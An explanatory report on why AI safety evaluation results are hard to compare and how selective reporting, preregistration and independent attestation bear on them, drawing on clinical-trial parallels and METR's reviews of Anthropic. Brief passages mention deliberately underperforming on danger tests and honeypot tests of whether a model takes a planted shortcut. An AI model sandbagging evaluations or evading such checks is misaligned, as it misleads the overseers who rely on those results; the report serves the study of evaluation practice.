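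xAI's 2025 model card for Grok 4 adds to the confusion. Its expert baseline is almost the same as SecureBio's 21.6%, so the 71% it gives for the website version seems to put a 2025 model about ten points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, which is at the top of SecureBio's chart. A difference in tools, questions or the treatment of refusals is a likelier explanation than a real lead, but xAI didn't explain what produced the higher score.

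### Three reports from 2025

The virology case comes from an audit that Reed, McCaslin and Righetti published in October 2025. They used the STREAM standard to grade the chemical and biological benchmarks in three model reports from that spring, which covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports they chose were among the most detailed of their time.

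For most tests, two of the three researchers graded every criterion separately and wrote down their reasons. Only one did the initial grading of the Gemini report, to save time. All three then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and invited the companies' safety teams to object. All three had helped write STREAM, so they were judging companies against their own standard. However, they published their reasoning, which lets others check the grades.

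Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one company, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any company. No report included an example question, a full account of elicitation or a clear statement of what results would have changed the company's conclusion. Reed and colleagues think companies may have withheld examples and elicitation details to avoid helping attackers, or may not have considered them important.

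The total of 16 is generous because it counts any criterion that one company met on a single test. Scores on individual tests were much lower. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 on a set of long-form questions about biological risks. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

The companies also used the same benchmarks differently. LAB-Bench contains several types of biology research questions, such as those about laboratory protocols, DNA sequences and scientific figures.

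| | o3 report | Claude Opus 4 report | Gemini 2.5 Pro report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the virology test | One correct answer | All correct answers | One correct answer |
| Gives experts' score on the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gives labelled confidence intervals for the virology test | No | No | Yes |
| Types of LAB-Bench question used | One, rewritten as open-ended | Four | Three |

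The virology scores of Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were not directly comparable because one test was harder than the other. The two reports that used the same format, on o3 and Gemini, gave different information about the result. Each company could easily have filled some of its gaps by copying a rival's practice. A confidence interval takes one calculation, and the experts' scores were available from the researchers who created the tests.

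Leaving out expert scores changed how dangerous Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared. Google compared it only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether its abilities were worrying. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the rest. However, as the researchers disclose, the experts took the virology test in a harder format than Gemini did, which makes Gemini look better than it should on that test.

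### Newer reports

Those three models are long out of date, and three reports from one spring are little evidence of current practice. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were already becoming more detailed. At least one difference has since narrowed. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) includes a "multi-select" virology test, so OpenAI now also uses a format in which a question can have several correct answers.

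But the best models now score almost three times as high as the experts on the virology test, so a further rise would reveal little about new dangers. Developers now use tests they wrote themselves to measure whether a model could help people who are already experts. MCNAIR, in a review of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic already treats the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic therefore concentrates on whether the model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. According to MCNAIR, the newest automated test for this, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, requires a model to design RNA sequences.

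OpenAI asks a similar question in a different way. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, has separate groups of biological tests for two levels of danger, "High" and "Critical", and a further group for information only. Turner quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several new tests, which include some of the eleven items that readers need:

- For Bio-Probe, the test based on 21 unpublished experimental results, OpenAI gives the purpose, the source of the results, and the form of the answer, which is a probability.
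- For EUREKA-Bench, in which the model invents methods for prediction tasks in biology, it gives the purpose, the subjects, and the two things it grades, accuracy and novelty.
- For the simulated laboratory work, it names the outside firm behind the test, describes the equipment that the simulation assumes, and admits that it has no threshold yet for a worrying result.

These details help readers interpret OpenAI's results, but not compare GPT-6.2 Astra with Mythos 5.1. A score for predicting experiments has no obvious equivalent in a test of RNA design, and other developers can't run Bio-Probe without the unpublished results.

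OpenAI also asked two experts in pandemic science to try to get new ideas for biological threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. It published their verdict that the model showed "weakness" at this, but withheld the findings as too dangerous. Another company could repeat the exercise with different experts and reach a different verdict, and readers could not tell whether the difference came from the models or the experts.

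Two companies may use the same benchmark to measure different things. Anthropic reports in a 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than the older Claude Opus 5 on almost all its tests of hacking ability, including one called ExploitGym. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an alignment test that uses ExploitGym problems to check whether the model resists a honeypot, a tempting shortcut that testers have planted. Because OpenAI's test measures restraint rather than skill, a high score on it would be reassuring, whereas a high score on Anthropic's would be worrying.

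The companies' overall conclusions also rest on different comparisons. OpenAI defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. Anthropic's summary describes Mythos 5.1 and its sister model as the strongest at hacking that the company has released. A company's strongest model at hacking could fall short of OpenAI's threshold or pass it easily.

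Reports can also change after publication. OpenAI updated the alignment section of its GPT-6 Astra report six days after releasing it, partly to clarify which tests it had created after training the model. Anyone comparing reports should therefore note the date of the version they used.

### A hundred thousand scores

*Evaluation Cards* is the largest study of how comparable AI results are. Its database holds about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. Most concern general abilities, not safety, so they are only an indirect guide to the safety tests in model reports.

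The researchers looked for a few basic settings that another team would need to repeat each test. For most benchmarks, these were only the maximum length of the model's answer and the model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary between runs. Each entry covered one model and one way of measuring it on a benchmark, and 96.5% of the 50,461 entries lacked at least one required setting. For agent tests, the researchers also looked for the test's plan and limits, and every entry for these tests lacked both.

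Most scores can still be interpreted without the temperature, so the 96.5% figure overstates how many results are useless to an ordinary reader. But these settings are easy to record, and testers who omit them have probably left out other details too. In 180 cases, a developer and an outside organisation had both reported a model's result on the same benchmark. The developers gave none of the basic settings in these cases, while the outside organisations gave 16.6% of them on average.

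Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark. When several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than the researchers' threshold of 5% in 94 of 181 cases (51.9%). Among all combinations with more than one reporter, only 7.2% showed a difference that large, presumably because many of those reporters had used different measures, so their scores could not be compared.

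Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, because the threshold is the same regardless of the size of the test. If a model has an even chance of getting each of 100 questions right, its scores on two identical tests would differ by more than five percentage points about 44% of the time, compared with about 2% of the time for 1,000 questions. The figure of 51.9% is therefore a good reason to check conflicting scores, but it doesn't show that half of them reflect different methods.

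Results that came only from the developer were much rarer for safety benchmarks (0.8%) than for agent benchmarks (15.1%). The low safety figure offers limited reassurance, because outsiders can run public safety benchmarks but not the private tests on which developers base many of their conclusions about dangerous abilities.

Scores are usually labeled with only the name of a benchmark. To prevent false comparisons, the researchers replaced this label with a path of five levels: the family (a group of related benchmarks), the composite (a collection that presents several benchmarks together, if the score comes from one), the individual benchmark, the split (the part of the benchmark that the model took) and the metric (the scoring rule).

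For example, someone might claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH, a family of mathematics tests. The path shows that the score came from a collection by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and that it measures accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 benchmark. A reader can then see that it isn't comparable with a score for all of MATH-500. The path could also distinguish o3's scores of 59% and 44% on the virology test, which come from different scoring rules.

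The path identifies what a score measures but not how the testers obtained it. Two scores can have the same path even though one model had web search and the other did not. The database therefore also flags differences in settings, but only when testers have reported those settings.

Inconsistent model names also make results harder to compare. The database treats "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" as names for one model, which is necessary to combine their results. This is risky with private models because a company can change the model behind a general name such as "gpt-4", so results from different months may belong to different versions.

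### Guidance, templates and shared formats

The simplest remedy is to give all testers the same advice. NIST's draft practices, NIST AI 800-2, cover benchmark tests from choosing a goal to reporting the results. NIST took comments on the draft until the end of March 2026. The International Network's own guidance, published in July, still linked to the draft.

According to Princeton University researchers' comments on the draft, NIST asks testers to consider publishing results for each question as well as the total, which would allow a more precise comparison of two models on the same questions. NIST also describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. The researchers wanted NIST to go further and treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. They had tested 14 models in more than 500 runs and found that accuracy had risen steadily in newer models, while overall reliability had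 improved only slightly. Ranking models by accuracy alone could therefore put an erratic model above a dependable one.

The International Network builds on NIST's draft and writes mainly for outside testers. It advises them to record the model version, the company that hosts the model, the version of the testing code and all the settings. The host matters because two companies can run the same model with different limits, or in a compressed form that performs worse. The Network suggests that testers first try a few questions and check whether the results roughly match the developer's published scores. A large gap may mean the set-up is faulty. This check works only if the developer has reported enough about its own test for outsiders to know what should match.

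Neither document would settle the comparisons that matter most for safety. The Network does not cover tests of safeguards or how to interpret results. Both documents also advise testers on how to work, but neither assigns anyone to check that they followed the advice.

If every company fills in the same report template, such as the one that comes with STREAM, readers can quickly find the answer format or the number of attempts and notice when it differs. But the results may still not be comparable, because two companies could complete the template perfectly for tests that have nothing in common.

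A shared data format takes less work than a form completed by hand, because software can fill it in. *Evaluation Cards* draws on a format called Every Eval Ever, which stores scores and settings and can convert records from several popular testing programs. *Evaluation Cards* argues that this is more realistic than asking people to complete another form, since earlier documentation of that kind did not catch on. The cards allow blank fields and assign no grades.

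The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the information the researchers looked for, and none linked to a preregistration. Software can copy a temperature setting from a log, but a person has to write down why a company chose a threshold and how it recruited its experts, and those facts matter more in a safety test.

The most direct way to get comparable scores is for one organisation to test every model. SecureBio does this for biology, and its chart shows Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of the virology test. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has also started a programme to test models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that process both images and text.

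Even when one organization tests every model, the scores may not be fully comparable. SecureBio excludes refused questions from its virology scores, so two models that refuse different questions are scored on different sets.

### The case against rigid standardisation

A regulator or industry body could require every developer to run the same tests in exactly the same way. That would make scores much easier to compare, but it could make them worse measures of danger.

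A fixed test set-up favours some models over others. If the required prompt suited one company's model, that model would look more capable than a rival that needed different instructions. An attacker could use other prompts, so the rival's low score would be falsely reassuring.

Once models far exceed the experts on a test, as they now do on the virology test, a rule requiring that test would produce comparable scores of little use. Developers could also train their models on the test's format, or tune them to score well, or to score badly if a low score helps them avoid restrictions. A standard test would need regular replacement, and results from each new test would not be comparable with earlier ones.

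When a test changes, testers can keep scores comparable by running both versions for a while. SecureBio gave GPT-6.2 Astra the original virology test and an updated one that is harder to answer through shortcuts, and the model scored about 61% on both. This suggests that the two versions are similarly difficult for that model. A model that relied on the shortcuts could still do much worse on the new version, so testers would need to run several models on both.

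Developers who use the same test also share its errors. The Princeton University researchers found that a benchmark for customer service agents had errors in its answer key, so agents that were confident in correct solutions looked overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, almost all the agents predicted their own success more accurately. Several companies using the faulty version would have reached the same wrong conclusion, and readers could easily have mistaken their agreement for confirmation.

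A compulsory list of benchmarks would also favour what is easy to measure. The International Network warns that automated scoring can lead testers to measure abilities that a machine can grade instead of those they care about. OpenAI's tests of novel research ideas are hard to compare with anything else, and one of its laboratory tests doesn't yet have a threshold. These tests may still reveal a danger that an established quiz would miss, but a developer that had to spend its limited testing time on a long list of required benchmarks might never run them.

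These objections apply more strongly to a long list of compulsory tests than to a short one. Developers could run two or three common tests under a standard prompt, then run them again with the best elicitation they could manage on a stated budget. The standard run would make models easier to compare, while the best attempt would be closer to what a determined attacker could achieve. They could do both runs with safeguards removed, report refusal rates separately for the released product, and choose the rest of their tests themselves. The extra runs would take time and computing power, and a company that expected an embarrassing comparison would have little reason to volunteer.

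## Can a fully reported result still be a selected one?

Yes, a company that ran twelve safety tests can publish only the eight with reassuring results and describe each one completely. Most checklist items concern the results that authors choose to show, so a reader who checked the eight tests against the list would find nothing missing. Medical researchers faced the same problem and began publicly recording their plans before they had results. This has only partly worked, because journals often publish articles that don't match the plans.

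### Switched outcomes and missing trials

Outcome switching means reporting outcomes other than those chosen in advance. According to *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, investigators may omit the planned primary outcome (the trial's main measure), add a new one, swap it with a secondary outcome, or change when they measure it. Investigators or their sponsors can also leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

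Investigators who measure many outcomes can often find a significant one by chance, even if the drug does nothing. Each outcome then has a 5% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level. With 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one does is about 64% (1 − 0.95^20). Outcomes in a real trial tend to be correlated, which lowers that figure, but investigators can also choose among time points and methods of analysis, which raises it.

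*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* shows how selection distorted the published evidence on antidepressants. Drug companies must register the trials they intend to use for approval with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so its files include trials that never reached a journal. Of 105 antidepressant trials, the FDA considered 53 positive and 52 negative or questionable. Journals published 52 of the positive trials but only 25 of the others. Ten of those 25 looked positive in print because the articles omitted unfavourable outcomes or switched primary and secondary ones. A reader of the journals alone would have counted 62 positive trials out of 77, or 81%, compared with 50% by the FDA's assessment.

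### Registering the plan first

In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that it would consider a trial for publication only if the investigators had registered it before enrolling the first participant. A registry entry is a dated public record of the trial's existence and what it will measure. The entry remains even if the trial is never published, and readers can compare it with the published article to see whether the investigators switched outcomes. Hopewell and colleagues report that registrations rose substantially after the announcement, though some investigators still don't register their trials.

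Registry entries are short and often ambiguous, so readers also need the protocol, the full plan for the trial. The *SPIRIT 2025 statement*, CONSORT's companion for protocols, has 34 items, including a version date and a precise definition of every outcome. It also calls for investigators to keep a dated record of each change. CONSORT then requires authors to give the registration number and date and say where to find the protocol.

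Both guidelines allow changes if investigators disclose them. Hopewell and colleagues quote a trial in which the planned primary outcome was death from any cause. Fewer patients died than expected, so the trial would have been too small to give a clear answer. Its committee therefore added a second primary outcome that also counted hospital admissions for heart disease. Because the monitors had noticed the low death rate in a masked analysis, it was harder to choose an outcome that favoured one treatment. A change made after investigators have compared the groups is much more suspicious, so authors should also report when they made the change.

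Trials may have reported benefits less often since registration became common. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit, while null results were more common among the later trials. Registration is a plausible reason, but standard care may also have improved, leaving less room for a new drug to help.

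### What happened when someone checked

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested whether leading journals hold authors to their plans. They examined all 67 trials that five journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, they looked for a protocol dated before it began or, failing that, the registry entry from that time. They then searched the article for every planned outcome and listed any new ones. If the trial's authors had declared a change, the researchers counted the outcome as correctly reported.

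The COMPare project found undeclared discrepancies between prespecified and reported outcomes in 58 of 67 trials (87%), and sent the journal a correction letter about each. The trials came from five journals, all listed as endorsers of CONSORT.

| Journal | Trials | Planned primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
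| BMJ | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| JAMA | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |

The Lancet took an average of 150 days to publish a letter. The BMJ formally corrected one trial, and no other journal corrected a trial's outcomes. The New England Journal of Medicine replied that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". It also argued that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, a task that took the researchers one to seven hours per trial. Both the New England Journal and JAMA blamed missing outcomes on a lack of space, yet their trial reports had added an average of 2.9 and 4.1 undeclared new outcomes, respectively. Editors at Annals said they relied on protocols more than registries, but none of the journal's five trials had a publicly available protocol that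 predated the trial.

The figure of 87% probably overstates the problem, because a single missing secondary outcome was enough for a trial to count. Thirteen trials (19%) did not report a planned primary outcome at all. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether the discrepancies changed a trial's conclusion, and the Annals editors maintained that those in their journal changed none. Goldacre and colleagues were also a party to the dispute they describe, but they published their coding for every trial and know of only two errors among 756 discrepancies.

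The problem continued after the project ended. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, a later study of trials in gastroenterology and liver journals, found a major discrepancy in 76 of 285 registered trials (27%).

### The lowest of ten scores

An AI developer has even more choices than a medical investigator. It can pick among model versions, tests, prompts and scoring rules, and it usually benefits from a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge.

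Suppose a company tests ten versions of a model, each of which would get 55% of all such questions right. The company would add safeguards at a score of 50%. Each score has a standard error of five points, which is typical of a test with 100 questions. A single version would score below 50% about 16% of the time. With ten versions, the chance that at least one does is 82%, and the lowest score averages about 47%, eight points below the true value. The company could publish that score with all eleven kinds of fact that readers need to interpret it. Even the confidence interval would mislead, because the usual calculation assumes that nobody picked the score for being low.

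The calculation treats the ten errors as independent. If all the versions answer the same 100 questions, an unusually easy or hard set will shift their scores together, and the lowest score will be less misleading.

A company can bias a safety score without intending to. It must choose one version of a model to release, and if it picks the one that looks safest in testing, that version's score will probably understate its risk. The company could correct the error by testing the chosen version again on new questions and reporting the second score.

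### A documented case

The best-documented case of this kind concerns tests of general ability, on which developers want the highest score. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. They identified 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release in April 2025, and ten from Google.

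To test how much a second attempt could help, they entered two identical copies of one of their own models. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance can easily explain the gap. A company allowed to keep the better score would have gained those places without improving its model.

The researchers disclose that most of them worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google. They couldn't see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they don't know how much Meta gained. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later gave some support to the suspicion that Meta had selected its results. According to The Decoder, he told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

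In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues cited the Arena study and warned that similar problems might arise in future safety testing. They gave no example of a developer picking among versions to get a better safety result, but the lack of an example is only weakly reassuring. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's versions because they appeared on a public website, while a developer's internal safety tests leave no public trace.

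### What a report would have to add

To reveal selection, a model report would need to list every evaluation the developer ran and every version it tested, with the scores. It would also need to give the date on which the developer fixed each threshold and a reason for every omission. The list could work like CONSORT's flow diagram, with tests in place of patients:

"We planned 12 tests and added two after seeing early results. We abandoned one because its answer key was wrong. We ran the other 13 on all four versions we considered for release. This report gives every score for 10 of them. We withhold the results of the other three, named below, because they could help an attacker."

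A statement like this discloses nothing dangerous, and a company can call its versions A to D if their real names are confidential. Listing every run would be harder, because developers may test a model constantly during training. A sensible limit would be to list all runs on versions that were candidates for release, and any earlier run the company cites as evidence.

Readers would still have to trust that the list is complete. Preregistration makes a false list riskier, because a company that omits a test named in its plan must explain the discrepancy. STREAM already has a criterion on whether developers preregistered which results would overturn their conclusions. *Evaluation Cards* checks for a public plan that predates the test and states the intended claims and the rules for including or excluding tasks.

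### Preregistered tests of AI

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is a good example from outside the AI companies. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that represent steps in making a virus. Before starting, the researchers registered completion of all three core tasks as the primary outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it.

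Other results favoured the AI group. In the task of growing cells, 69% of that group succeeded, against 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 80% against 63%. Without a registered outcome, someone who wanted to raise the alarm could have led with the significant difference, and a company that wanted to calm people could have reported only the three-task result. Hong and colleagues reported all of these results, along with a later pooled estimate that they labelled post hoc, a 1.4-fold increase in success (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). Even with preregistration, the trial was inconclusive, because so few people finished the core tasks that it could easily have missed a real effect.

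The researchers also disclosed and explained a change to their plan. After the study, but before they knew which participants had used AI, they cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure.

A developer could publish only the hash of its safety plan before testing and show the plan to others later. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, so others could check that the plan had stayed the same. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) recorded the hash of a file containing its predictions, prompts, pass criteria and scoring scripts. But a developer could also publish the hashes of ten different plans and reveal only the most convenient one, so a public register would need to show how many plans each developer had filed and require an account of each.

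### Do tests change too fast?

A plan can allow for some change, though developers might object that models and tests change too quickly for a fixed one. When two new models came out during Hong and colleagues' trial, participants received access to them.

A developer can also write the plan before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes this for studies that use language models to label data, where researchers can adjust the prompt until they get the answer they want. Under this method, researchers register everything, then use the first suitable model released afterwards. The paper tests the method on two tasks with no real effect to find, including detecting AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020. Set-ups that produced a false result with one model failed to produce one with the next in 74% of cases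 on one task and 73% on the other.

An AI company could similarly commit to its questions, scoring rule and threshold while still working with its current model. The next model may need different prompts, so the plan should set a budget for finding good prompts rather than the prompts themselves.

The objection is stronger for dangers that nobody foresaw. Testers who notice something alarming must be free to investigate it, and they can report the result as unplanned, as CONSORT asks authors to do with analyses they add later. A company has little reason to invent an alarming result about its own model, so even weak unplanned evidence of danger deserves a follow-up. Readers should be more suspicious of an unplanned test that suggests the model is safe, because the company benefits from that result.

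## How can withheld details be checked, and by whom?

An independent evaluator can examine what a company keeps from the public and publish a signed statement, called an attestation, of what it saw and concluded. Evaluators already write something close to this for several AI companies. Readers can then rely on facts they cannot see, provided they know how much the evaluator was allowed to examine and who could change the text. But a journal editor has the power to hold back a report, and an evaluator does not. As of December 2026, the European Union's AI Office comes closest to having that power.

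### What to publish in place of a withheld detail

Some details are hazardous to publish, because a test question about growing a virus may teach readers something about growing viruses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends publishing one example question with the dangerous part, such as the name of the virus, blacked out. For a whole set of questions, ISED suggests that evaluators explain how they created and validated the set, and add metadata, such as the number of questions and their subjects, and possibly invented examples. Testers who find a way around a model's safeguards can describe the set-up in general terms and send the method itself to the developer or a government institute.

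Other details would spoil the test if published. A company's test questions, for example, may end up in the training data of later models. Evaluators can instead publish some of the questions and keep the rest private. SecureBio shares one set of its tasks with nobody and regularly compares models' scores on that set with their scores on the tasks it does share. If a model gets 70% on the shared tasks but only 50% on equally difficult private ones, it has probably seen some of the shared tasks, or something very like them.

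SecureBio also gives developers only overall statistics, so that they can't work out which tasks their model failed and train it on those. Withholding the results for each question makes it harder for readers to compare two models precisely. But an evaluator that tested both models could calculate the difference itself and publish it with a confidence interval.

Protecting trade secrets is the third reason to withhold details. A company may not want rivals to learn what data it used or how it got the best performance from its model. The Forum suggests the company could still publish the number of hours its staff spent on elicitation, or general methods such as tool use. The company could also disclose that it left certain data, such as virology papers, out of training.

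Of the reasons for withholding details, commercial sensitivity is the easiest to abuse, because an embarrassing fact is often commercially sensitive too. In a 2025 risk report, Anthropic redacted text that would make misuse more likely, and commercially sensitive text if the public benefit of publishing it was too small to justify the exposure. A company has a stake in whether its commercially sensitive text is published, so someone else should review that decision.

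### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The Forum's tiers set out its member companies' preliminary thinking on who should see which details of a biological safety test.

| Who sees the details | What they see |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question and scientific field; an outline of the methods; the participants' background; the models tested; example tasks; how the testers calculated the results; the main findings; the limitations |
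| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers | The full threat model; detailed methods; detailed analysis of the results; elicitation techniques |
| Only those who need the details to protect against the risk, such as the developer or a government agency | Specific weaknesses in a model; training data; private test sets |

The Forum recommends that testers publish their methods and results in full when they use a public benchmark. It also allows details to move between tiers. For example, testers could share a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

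The public tier contains most of what readers need to interpret a safety result, with elicitation the main exception. The Forum acknowledges that many experts want elicitation techniques to be public and that it could not find enough agreement. Its compromise is to publish only the effort and the general approach. That would usually be enough to interpret a result, as long as the developer also gave the number of attempts and the tools.

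The tier can also depend on the result. If a test shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. This makes sense because developers often use such claims to justify releasing a model with fewer safeguards. But developers should still name every test whose results they withhold, or the public record will make their models look safer than they are.

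Under the Forum's scheme, nobody in a trusted network has to read what a developer shares or tell the public whether it supports the developer's claims.

### What an attestation must state

STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, fills part of this gap by recommending that developers leave hazardous details out of a model report, show them to an independent party such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the report. The missing details then count as reported. STREAM lists the criteria most likely to need this treatment, but developers may use it for any detail they reasonably believe the public shouldn't see.

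The rule is useful only if the statement is specific. Readers would learn almost nothing from "Independent experts reviewed our methods", because the experts might have spent an afternoon looking at slides.

The evaluator should state exactly what it saw, including how many transcripts it read and who picked them. Suppose a company has 500 transcripts of its model's answers, and the grader made a serious mistake on 25 of them. An evaluator who reads 20 transcripts at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one mistake, and one who reads 60 has about a 96% chance. Neither figure applies if the company picked the transcripts. The evaluator should also state what it asked for and did not get, so that readers don't assume it checked everything.

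Readers also need to know who paid the evaluator and who could edit its text. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, covers these points in its AEF-1 standard, which SecureBio helped to write. SecureBio explains how it applies the standard:

- It asks for versions of the model without safeguards, lists the versions it received, and tells readers if its access was too limited.
- It discloses whether the developer paid, and never accepts money that depends on the results.
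- It chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the writing of its public reports.
- Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings.
- If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

SecureBio goes beyond the standard by publishing, where it can, its own report or statement alongside the company's, which makes it harder for the company to quote SecureBio selectively.

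Staufer and colleagues proposed a similar idea, "audit cards", in 2025. An audit card describes an evaluation's result and its circumstances, including who the auditors were, what access and computing power they had, and whether anyone reviewed their work. It would be particularly useful for comparing attestations, because a favourable verdict means more from auditors who had full access than from auditors who saw only a draft.

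For the hazardous-biology test on which a model scored 42%, a useful attestation might read:

"We read all 50 questions and a random sample of 60 of the 500 transcripts. The published example is typical. The full prompts and grading instructions match the company's summary. We could not search the training data, so we don't know whether the model had seen the questions. The company paid our costs, and payment did not depend on what we found. It could remove trade secrets from this statement but could not change our conclusions. It removed one sentence about its software, and the removal does not affect our conclusions. We confirm the score of 42%, but we do not agree that this score rules out the model giving serious help to a beginner."

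The last sentence matters because an evaluator can confirm every withheld fact and still reject the company's conclusion.

AEF-1 is voluntary, and the evaluators who adopt it mostly judge for themselves whether they follow it. STREAM's rule calling for attestations has a related weakness, because organisations that could supply them helped to write it. Two of STREAM's eight authors worked at SecureBio and two at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, though few other people had the necessary experience.

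### METR's assessments of Anthropic

METR published two assessments of Anthropic in late 2026, on very different terms. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe. The reviewers relied only on the internal version of the company's August risk report and describe their work as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its comments but kept their conclusions.

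Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had far more access for the November assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

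METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

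Readers can see some of the evidence. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The public evidence is therefore compatible with a small acceleration or a very large one. To accept "about twice", readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redacted material included the analysis of what might slow progress, which any forecaster would need.

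An attestation works well for a plain fact, such as how many questions the model refused, because any competent evaluator would report the same number. It works less well here because, as METR warns, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders may have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, adds that published evidence lets outsiders tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

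On the same day, METR published a shorter review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The private version of Anthropic's risk report, which METR had read, was less certain than the public one (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a figure of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

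The public wording may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than two. A reader with a checklist would have found a claim about effect size and ticked that item. Only someone who had read both versions could see that the public one left out most of the uncertainty.

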